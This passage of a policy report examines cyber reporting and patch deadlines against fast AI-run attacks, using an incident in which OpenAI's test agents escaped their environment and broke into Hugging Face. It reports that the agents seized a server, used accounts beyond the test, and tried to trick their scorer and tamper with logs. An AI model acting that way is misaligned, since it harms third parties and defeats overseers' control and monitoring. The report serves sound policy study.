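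OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious network activity to the same kind of test, but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They took it offline, added safeguards and told the software's maker about the vulnerability the next day. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

If the clock had started on 5 July, all four deadlines would have expired before the agents obtained anything from Hugging Face. But a report at that point would have described an attack on one of OpenAI's servers, so the authority receiving it could not have known to warn Hugging Face. The report might still have helped by forcing a senior manager to examine the incident. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not then understand the significance of the agents' messages to one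 another.

The espionage campaign is harder to compare with the deadlines because many dates are missing. If a victim noticed the spies just as they began copying a database, the copying would have ended two to six hours later, so even a report made within six hours could have come too late to stop it. But if the spies' access then passed to another team that stayed for months, every deadline would have expired long before the harm ended. For a victim that noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted it, any deadline that runs from awareness would have started only then.

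Most rules would have required the victims to report. A rule like India's, which covers whoever notices an incident, could also have applied to Anthropic. If the deadlines had run from Anthropic's detection, all four would have expired during its ten-day investigation. A warning on the first day might have reached organisations the group had chosen but not yet entered, although Anthropic would not yet have identified all of them.

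### Which laws actually applied

Anthropic has not named the victims of the espionage campaign, so we can't say which of them had to report. DORA, India's six-hour rule, the SEC's rule and the 36-hour rule for US banks were all in force, but each would have applied only to some kinds of victim. No AI-specific law in California or New York yet required Anthropic to report.

India's rule may have been the strictest that applied to the Hugging Face break-in, since Hugging Face and OpenAI presumably both have Indian customers. In its notice, Hugging Face mentions law enforcement but no cyber security authority. European privacy law could also have required a report within 72 hours if the agents had exposed personal data in a way that put people at risk. This is uncertain because the only customer records they read were operational data about searches.

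Several other rules probably did not apply. CIRCIA's reporting duties were not in force, and neither company appears to have been listed on a US stock exchange. The EU's duty to report exploited flaws in products began two months later. Even if it had been in force, the maker of the compromised server software OpenAI used might have asked whether an AI agent being tested by its owner counts as a "malicious actor".

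### When the developer knows more than the victim

Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it, but it wrote in its notice of 16 July that it did not know which model. OpenAI had the agents' activity on its own systems but had not connected it with the break-in. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

The companies made the connection on 20 July almost by chance. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts, from OpenAI's conference talk, that OpenAI had found some stolen credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

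Other victims may have known even less. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its 21 July notice that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. On 28 July it was still notifying the services' owners, more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Owners who had noticed nothing depended on being told, like the Indian organisations in CERT-In's October warning.

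The developer cannot replace the victim as a source of information. Anthropic could see what the spies asked Claude to do, but not everything that happened on the victims' networks. Hugging Face could check which of its files the agents had changed, but OpenAI could not do this alone. An authority would therefore need reports from both the developer and the victim, and a way to recognise that they described the same incident.

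A developer also has less reason to report its own failed test than a customer's crime. Anthropic could present itself as the company that caught the spies in the espionage case, while OpenAI had to admit that its own agents were the intruders, which exposed it to lawsuits. According to The Decoder, METR asked AI companies after the OpenAI incident to log such cases systematically and have the most serious investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

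### The duties of AI developers in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require reports from developers of the most advanced models:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start event | Developer discovers a critical safety incident | Developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred |
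| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour report | New York State |

If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, a 72-hour report would have been due on 23 July and a 15-day report on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. Counted from 5 July, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, before the agents took anything from Hugging Face, and the 15-day deadline on 20 July, a week after they finished. California's ordinary 15-day deadline is therefore too long to help a victim during an attack like this one. It could still help officials learn about failures that companies would not otherwise disclose.

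But SB 53 may not have required a report of the Hugging Face break-in, which caused none of the harms in the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The definition covers some thefts of a model and losses of control over one, but only if they cause death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

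The remaining possibility is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to trick the test's scoring system and tamper with logs, which looks like deception. OpenAI could answer that it had asked the models to hack during a test, but a regulator could reply that OpenAI had not asked them to escape. SB 53 reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

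New York's deadline is much shorter, but lawmakers revised the RAISE Act to bring it closer to SB 53, so there are likely to be similar arguments about which incidents count. California's 24-hour rule would not have helped either, since nobody was in imminent physical danger. Neither law appears to require the developer to notify the organisation its model attacked, even though that organisation can act fastest on the information.

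### What California alleges about timing

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped their test environment (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). As reported, the case does not rest on a missed reporting deadline.

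OpenAI's chronology gives the allegation some support. An internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May, and two more warnings followed on 27 June and 5 July. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. But it did act on the July warning, and the agents then got out through a different vulnerability. A court will have to decide whether resuming the tests two days later was careless.

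The state also complains about what OpenAI disclosed afterwards. According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control during testing but had made only 27 public. The state served a subpoena on 30 September and, according to Smalley, claims OpenAI answered with little more than public information and redacted messages. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) had already announced its own subpoena on 24 August.

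*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI points to its technical report, the independent investigation and its new safeguards. If the state's figures are right, investigators learned of more than 50 incidents that the public had not heard about. A reporting duty that defined incidents broadly might have revealed them earlier. The figures do not show how serious those incidents were.

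### What the two cases cannot show about ordinary crime

AI developers could identify both attacks because the models ran on their systems. A criminal who runs a downloadable model on rented computers leaves no record with the model's developer. A duty on developers would therefore miss many AI-run crimes, though nobody knows how many.

Neither case shows how fast an AI-run ransomware attack would go, because neither attacker was after money. The spies wanted intelligence, and OpenAI's agents were looking for test answers. The agents ran on an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, and hundreds of copies worked at once. Few criminal groups could match that today, though human criminals can already be fast without those advantages.

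Hugging Face was an unusual victim too, because it used AI to detect the attack and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Commercial models refused to process the attack data, so it ran an open model on its own hardware. Even so, three days after the attack ended, the company was still working out whether the agents had reached customer data. A small company without such tools would probably know far less when a 72-hour report was due.

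The Hugging Face case also shows that AI-run attacks are not always over within minutes. The agents ran their first command more than 11 hours after they first read internal data, and they stayed for almost two days after that. A person who had understood the alerts on Saturday afternoon would have had time to disconnect the agents.

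## Which rules assume a slow attacker, and how they could change

The table below sorts the rules by how they fail against a fast attacker. "Too long" means the attack takes less time than the deadline allows. "No patch" means the deadline cannot start until a fix exists, so it does not cover zero-days. "Late start" means the deadline starts only after somebody notices, confirms or grades something. "Calendar" means weekends, holidays or periodic scans add days. The last column estimates how much of its purpose each rule would lose if attacks took minutes instead of days.

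| Rule | Start event | Duration | Purpose | Failures | Dependence on a slow attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's BOD 19-02 | A scan detects the flaw | 15 or 30 days | Prevent break-ins | Too long, calendar | High |
| CISA's BOD 22-01 | KEV listing | Usually 2 weeks | Prevent break-ins | Too long, no patch, late start | High |
| CISA's BOD 26-04 | KEV listing, or discovery on the agency's system | 3 to 60 days, or next upgrade | Prevent break-ins, find intruders | Too long, no patch, late start | High, except for forensic triage |
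| Cyber Essentials | Release of the fix | 14 days | Prevent break-ins | Too long, no patch | High |
| Essential Eight | Release of the fix | 48 hours to a month | Prevent break-ins | Too long, no patch | High |
| PCI DSS | Release of the fix | One month | Prevent break-ins | Too long, no patch | High |
| CERT-In's Blueprint (voluntary) | Not defined | 12 hours to 5 days | Contain or fix flaws | Late start | Medium |
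| CERT-In's Directions | Noticing the incident | 6 hours | Help victims, save evidence, warn others | Late start | Medium |
| DORA | Classification as major | 4 hours | Supervise firms, stop problems spreading | Late start, calendar | Medium |
| NIS2 | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours | Help victims, warn others | Too long, late start | Medium |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Awareness of exploitation | 24 hours | Warn users, oversee products | Too long, late start | Medium |
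| US bank rule | Bank determines that a reportable incident has occurred | 36 hours | Stop problems spreading | Late start | Medium |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Warn others, study attacks | Too long, late start | Medium |
| China, incidents | Learning of a serious incident | 1 to 4 hours | Manage national emergencies | Late start | Low |
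| China, product flaws | Learning of the flaw | 2 days | Get flaws fixed, inform the government | None | Low |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Discovery or determination of a critical safety incident | 15 days or 72 hours | Show officials how AI models fail | Late start | Low |
| SEC Item 1.05 | Company decides the incident is material | 4 business days | Inform investors | Late start, calendar | Low |

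Patch deadlines depend most on attacker speed, because a patch prevents a break-in only if the firm installs it before the attack. CERT-In's Blueprint depends on attacker speed less than other patching rules do, since a firm can comply by disconnecting a system. Reports meant as warnings depend on it partly, because a faster attacker leaves fewer firms to warn, but these reports also help authorities save evidence and supervise firms. Disclosure to investors hardly depends on it, except when a company has to file while an intruder is still in its systems.

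Several rules set very short deadlines but start the clock too late. If an intruder stays hidden for 14 days, even China's one-hour limit produces a report only 17% sooner than a 72-hour limit would, counting from the intrusion. Most reforms of patch deadlines so far have also shortened the time allowed, and have done less to change when the clock starts.

### Shorter deadlines

CISA is the most prominent advocate of shorter patch deadlines. Butera told reporters that defenders "cannot afford to take weeks" to patch systems that attackers can exploit automatically and in bulk, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. VulnCheck's Garrity told CyberScoop that guidance from India and the UK also favors shorter deadlines.

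A shorter deadline helps only when the existing deadline is too long. It prevents many attacks that begin after the patch is released, but by Mandiant's 2023 figures, even a one-day deadline would have come too late for 74% of exploited vulnerabilities.

The main burden is staff time. The Record reports that many federal agencies lack advanced security expertise, so they may struggle even to answer the directive's four questions. CISA has offered to help them with the forensic analysis.

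After the 2015 directive, federal agencies left far fewer critical flaws open for more than 30 days, so a binding deadline can change behaviour. But among organisations in general, the share of KEV vulnerabilities fully fixed fell from 38% one year to 26% the next, according to Verizon figures that CISA cites. Most of these organisations had no legal duty to meet CISA's deadlines, so the drop is better evidence of limited capacity than of a failed rule.

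A shorter deadline can leave firms more exposed if fewer of them meet it. Consider an example in which attackers reach 5% of vulnerable servers a day, and firms that miss the deadline patch on day 43, the median that Verizon found. If 90% of firms meet a 14-day deadline, the average firm has a 55% chance of being attacked before it patches. If only 30% meet a three-day deadline, the chance is 67%. The three-day deadline lowers the risk only if more than about 45% of firms meet it. These compliance rates are invented, but a regulator could measure the real ones before cutting a deadline.

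### Treating every exploit as automatable

FedRAMP already requires cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they cannot. Other regulators could copy this rule. It prevents late starts caused by waiting for an analyst to rate the flaw, and it keeps old ratings from going out of date as AI improves.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) offers some evidence that AI could speed up attacks. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.5 a difficult reverse-engineering task, which means working out how a program works without its source code. The model finished in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while a human expert needs about 12 hours. The newest models had also completed both of the institute's simulated attacks on small company networks.

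Nobody was defending those networks, so the Bank cautions that the tests do not show that attacks would work reliably against well-defended targets. That caution matters less here because CISA's definition of "automatable" covers an attack only up to the break-in, and often nobody is watching a forgotten server on the internet.

The drawback is more work on flaws that may never matter, including all those that US agencies could otherwise leave until the next upgrade. A regulator could avoid some of this work by applying the assumption only to systems that outsiders can reach.

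### Whether zero-days make patch deadlines secondary

Some specialists think faster patching will not be enough. *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) reports that Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, told a Dublin conference in November 2026 that organisations "can't patch their way out of AI". He cited PHP2Shell, a vulnerability disclosed in October. The first reported attempts to exploit it came 19 minutes after disclosure, but Amazon had detected one four days earlier. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has also argued that "patch faster" is of limited help as AI speeds up the discovery of zero-days, according to the show notes for Risky Business' *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*.

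O'Brien also cited the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the time from disclosure to confirmed exploitation. The average time fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026, and the site's prediction for 2027 is a minute. That prediction deserves little weight, because it extends a short trend and a few extreme cases can shift the average. VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within a month barely changed over the same period.

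In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, only 30% of newly exploited vulnerabilities were more than a year old. This is evidence against the usual reply that most victims fall to old flaws they could have patched. Heaton's median of 242 days seems to support that reply, but the delay before CISA lists a flaw inflates that figure.

Neither side's figures include the number of victims. If a spy agency used a zero-day against 20 ministries, and criminals then used it against 980 companies in the month after the patch, the flaw would count as a zero-day in Mandiant's data, even though 98% of the victims were attacked when a patch was available. WannaCry in 2017 and some of the SharePoint attacks in 2025 came after the patch.

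The reply is therefore probably right about ordinary victims of criminals, although nobody seems to have published figures that would prove it. It is wrong about organisations that spies target first. Both arguments apply only to a minority of break-ins, because most intruders get in without an exploit.

Patch deadlines are still useful against the second wave of attackers. The first wave needs a different remedy.

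### Containment first, patching second

O'Brien recommends that security teams measure their "mean time to mitigate" instead of their average time to patch. CERT-In's 12-hour guidance has a similar aim, and BOD 26-04 rewards agencies that take a system off the internet. Containment fixes both the "too long" and "no patch" failures, because a firm can disconnect a server within minutes, before any patch exists.

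Some of O'Brien's measures do not need a start event, because a company can take them before anyone has discovered a flaw. It can block every program it has not approved, or give each AI agent only the permissions its task requires. Symantec sells products for this kind of defence, but the reasoning holds whichever vendor a company buys from.

When the Dutch Institute of Vulnerability Disclosure was attacked in September 2026, most of the delay in stopping the attack came after detection. AI agents acted on their own after the break-in. According to Symantec's analysis of the institute's report, detection took 19 minutes, but the response began 19 hours later, and containment took another nine hours. Coker quotes O'Brien as saying that defenders this slow cannot compete with an attacker "operating at machine speed".

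Faster detection would have saved at most 19 minutes of those 28 hours. If software had isolated the affected machines when it raised the alarm, the agents would have lost more than a day. This is only one case, but it resembles the attack on Hugging Face, where security tools also raised signals that nobody acted on in time.

Containment can also disrupt services. If a hospital disconnects its imaging server to stop an intruder, its surgeons can't see scans. The Bank of England warns that if a shared supplier shuts down as a precaution, several financial firms could lose a service at once. A 12-hour containment rule without exceptions would therefore sometimes cause the kind of outage it was meant to prevent.

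Compliance is also harder to check. An auditor can see which version of a program a server runs, but needs good records to confirm that somebody blocked access to it three months ago. Firms may describe weak measures, such as closer monitoring, as containment.

CERT-In would also need to say when its 12-hour deadline starts. The Hacker News (2026) assumes it starts when somebody flags the vulnerability.

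A workable rule would have two deadlines. The first would give a firm perhaps 12 hours to remove outside access, switch off the vulnerable feature, or record why it can do neither. The second would give it 14 days to install the patch, so that a temporary fix does not become permanent. A firm that patched within the 12 hours would meet both. Neither step removes an intruder who is already inside, so the rule would also need something like CISA's forensic triage for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

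### Automatic updates and the CrowdStrike outage

In May 2026 the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates for flaws that AI would help find. It recommended automatic updates and hot patching wherever suppliers offer them, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*. *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* (Paganini, 2026) describes the approach as "update by default", with exceptions for safety-critical systems.

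Automatic updates can cut the time it takes to install a patch from weeks to hours, and they also run on weekends. They are the best remedy for patching deadlines that are too long, wherever a firm can tolerate them. But they can also spread a faulty update to millions of computers before anyone notices the fault.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The computers crashed, and staff had to repair them by hand, one at a time. Doan and Day (2024) give Microsoft's count of 8.5 million affected devices in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*. According to Semafor, the insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, would lose $5.4 billion and that the worldwide cost could reach $15 billion. The worldwide figure would be about $1,800 per device.

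*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the outage's effect on American hospitals by repeatedly checking which of their systems responded over the internet. It detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 disrupted services examined, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including imaging, fetal monitoring and access to health records. Most hospital services (58%) recovered within six hours, but 8% were out for more than 48. The study did not measure harm to patients or cover systems that couldn't be observed from the internet.

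CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024) explains that the update was a configuration file for gathering data on possible new attack techniques. It was not a security patch, and no patch deadline required anyone to install it. The outage is therefore evidence about sending any update to everyone at once, but it provides little evidence about whether a 14-day patch deadline is better than a three-day one.

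It is still a serious warning, because it affected fewer than 1% of Windows machines. A similar fault in an automatic update to Windows itself could affect about a hundred times as many.

An attack does more harm to an individual hospital than a short outage caused by an update. When an attack forces a hospital to work without its systems, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average and costs about $10 million, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, an article on the CrowdStrike outage. A hospital would lose as much time in 96 six-hour outages. By that measure, an automatic update is worthwhile even if it is dozens of times more likely to cause a short outage than to prevent an attack.

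But the comparison overstates the case for automatic updates. The 24-day average leaves out attacks that hospitals stopped early. A bad update also hits many hospitals on the same morning, so they cannot send patients to one another as they could if an attack disabled only one.

CrowdStrike responded with a plan to test each update on a small group first, extend it to larger groups in stages and withdraw it if problems appeared, according to The Stack. It also gave customers more control over when updates arrive. If the faulty file had gone to 1% of the affected devices first and the crashes had stopped the release, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

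Staging makes the last group wait. During a six-hour wait, a server has about a 1% chance of being attacked if attackers reach 5% of vulnerable servers a day, and a 16% chance if they reach half. At the faster rate, an attack during a 14-day wait would be almost certain. Staged updates also deal with a problem in the advice of Beattie and colleagues, which is that somebody has to install a faulty patch before others can learn from it. The vendor chooses who installs the patch first and watches for crashes, so careful firms no longer have to rely on careless ones to find the faults.

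### Outages from patching more often

The Bank of England expects financial firms to patch faster and more often, and thinks this will cause more errors and disruption. It expects this even in the best of the three AI scenarios its Financial Policy Committee considered, in which defenders stay ahead of attackers. Bailey (2026), the Bank's governor, told a parliamentary committee that the volume of patching could become a systemic risk even without any malicious use of AI. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, adds that staff may tire of constant changes and run short of time to test them.

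The number of discovered flaws has grown. Palo Alto Networks, which makes security equipment, usually reported fewer than five CVEs a month but reported 26 in May 2026. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. But a bank's risk of an outage depends more on how many separate products need urgent updates in the same week than on how many bugs those updates fix, because a single browser update can fix hundreds.

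The Bank doesn't estimate how often patches fail or how much rushing them raises the failure rate. Beattie and colleagues found that 18% of patches were faulty, but that figure is 25 years old. Regulators who want banks to patch within days should collect a current one, because it could be low enough to dismiss the objection or high enough to justify longer testing.

The Bank's description of the work suggests that firms could save time by cutting the waits between steps, without testing less. Staff have to rule out false alarms, judge how serious a flaw is, find the affected systems, assign the job, prepare the fix, test it and install it. If a flaw waits 12 hours before each of these seven steps, the waits add three and a half days to the time the work itself takes. A firm that removed four of them would save two days and could use one of those days for more testing.

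So the Bank's concern is a good argument against making every patch urgent, but a weaker one against short deadlines for a few dangerous flaws. The Bank itself endorsed the joint statement that told firms to fix flaws more quickly while limiting the operational risks.

### Old machines and small firms

Some systems have no patch to install. NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* notes that industrial networks often contain obsolete products because factories and utilities keep equipment for so long. If a controller's maker stopped supporting it ten years ago, a deadline that starts at patch release never begins.

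The NCSC advises replacing unsupported systems or bringing them back into support, especially if outsiders can reach them. That can take years and cost a great deal when the obsolete computer is part of a hospital scanner or a production line. Until then, a rule could require the owner to keep the machine off the internet at all times, so that nobody has to react when a new flaw appears. Safety-critical equipment that does get patches needs a longer testing period, and needs to be isolated until the patch is installed.

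Small firms have a different difficulty with a 12-hour rule, which assumes that someone can respond at any hour. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs, so a firm with one IT employee cannot do it. According to the Bank of England, smaller financial firms often have simpler systems because they rely on outside suppliers, but they have less expertise and can less easily absorb the cost of faster fixes. The Bank sees a stronger case for practical tools and shared defences.

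For most small firms, automatic updates and a supplier with staff on duty at night would help more than a tighter deadline. A certification scheme such as Cyber Essentials could keep its 14-day limit for firms that patch by hand and set stricter requirements for suppliers that serve many firms.

### Reports that software sends at detection

Jacob Krell suggests that the EU copy CISA's automatic sharing of indicators. This idea could be extended so that a victim's security software sends the technical details when it detects an attack, and people add the explanation later. That would remove much of the delay before reporting starts, because nobody would have to classify the incident first.

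At the Dutch institute, an automatic report could have gone out 19 minutes into the attack. If an unread alert counts as noticing an incident, an Indian company in the same position might have missed its six-hour reporting deadline about 13 hours before anyone began to respond. Automatic reports would not help if the software never detected the intruder.

They would also address part of the industry's complaint about paperwork, because a file that software sends automatically takes nobody away from the response. Staff would still be pulled away if the authority replied to each file with a list of questions, so the rule should bar routine follow-up until the victim has contained the attack.

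The greatest difficulty is for the agencies that receive the reports. India's government counted about 2.4 million incidents in 2025, or 6,600 a day. If an analyst spent ten minutes reading each report, CERT-In would need about 140 people working eight hours every day of the year. Reporting at detection would add many false alarms, which would require still more analysts. CISA has been short of staff too.

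Only software could sort reports at that volume, and it would make mistakes. An attacker could send false reports so that other firms block harmless addresses. Receiving systems would have to check who sent each report and wait for a second victim's report before recommending a block, which would lose some of the time saved. Companies would also need a legal assurance that sending an automatic report does not count as admitting a breach, or their lawyers would have the feature turned off.

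There is little evidence yet on how well this would work. The EU's new platform for product flaws cannot connect to companies' software. A trial among a few hundred banks or hospitals would show how many alerts are real and how soon a warning reaches the other participants. Authorities should also have a deadline for warning other organisations, since none of the reporting rules in the table sets a firm one.

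### Duties on vendors and AI developers

A vendor can protect all its customers with one change, which no customer's patch deadline can do. The NCSC wants technology companies to use more memory safety and containment technologies. Memory-safe software prevents a common type of flaw, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use. CHERI, a chip design that the NCSC recommends, enforces similar limits in hardware. These measures reduce the "no patch" problem by leaving fewer zero-days to find. However, vendors will need years to rebuild old products, and customers will pay for much of the work.

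The Cyber Resilience Act sets no firm deadline for telling users about an exploited flaw. With a 24-hour deadline, customers could contain the flaw sooner while they waited for the patch, though attackers would also learn which product to study.

The Bank of England says that companies outside its control, including AI developers, affect how quickly flaws are found and fixed. METR wants developers to log harmful incidents, but requiring them to notify any organisation their models attack would do more to limit damage. California's and New York's laws seem to lack this requirement.

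If OpenAI had been required to give notice within 24 hours of linking its agents to the break-in, the notice would have come too late for Hugging Face but could have helped the owners of the four other services. To help the first victim, the duty to give notice would have to start when a developer learns that its agents have left their test environment, even if it does not yet know where they went.

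Such a duty would cost developers little compared with testing the models. But it would miss criminals who run downloadable models on their own computers.

### Reviewing deadlines against measured attack speed

Australia's ASD shortened its patch deadlines in 2023 after assessing how quickly attackers exploit flaws. None of the rules in the table requires regular reviews of this kind. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in June 2026 that would direct CISA to work with industry and regulators on modernising cyber defence, and the bill might be an opportunity to add such a requirement.

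A regulator would first have to choose a measure of attack speed, and the resulting deadline could depend on that choice. The Zero Day Clock's average for 2026 is one day. VulnCheck's median for the first half of the year is 80 days, largely because it includes old flaws. Most firms could not meet a deadline based on the one-day average, while a deadline based on the 80-day median would be too long to be useful.

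A better guide is the share of flaws, excluding zero-days, that attackers exploit within a given number of days of the patch. In Mandiant's 2023 data, attackers exploited about 30% of these flaws within a week, so a regulator willing to accept that level of risk would set a seven-day deadline. If next year's data showed 50% within a week, the regulator would have to either shorten the deadline or accept more risk, and explain which it had chosen.

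The data would need to improve before the rules change. Mandiant's figures for flaws first exploited after the patch are based on 41 cases. Security companies choose what to count, and many profit from alarming numbers. Regulators could collect better data through the reports they already require if every report had to include when the break-in occurred, when the victim detected it and which flaw the attacker used. DORA's reports already include the first two.

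Frequent changes would be hard on small firms, which need time to learn a rule and adjust their contracts. One review a year, with six months' notice, would be manageable, though a sudden jump in attack speed could make the deadline obsolete between reviews. If most attacks begin within an hour of the patch's release, the formula will produce a deadline that nobody can meet by patching, and the regulator will have to set a deadline for containment instead.
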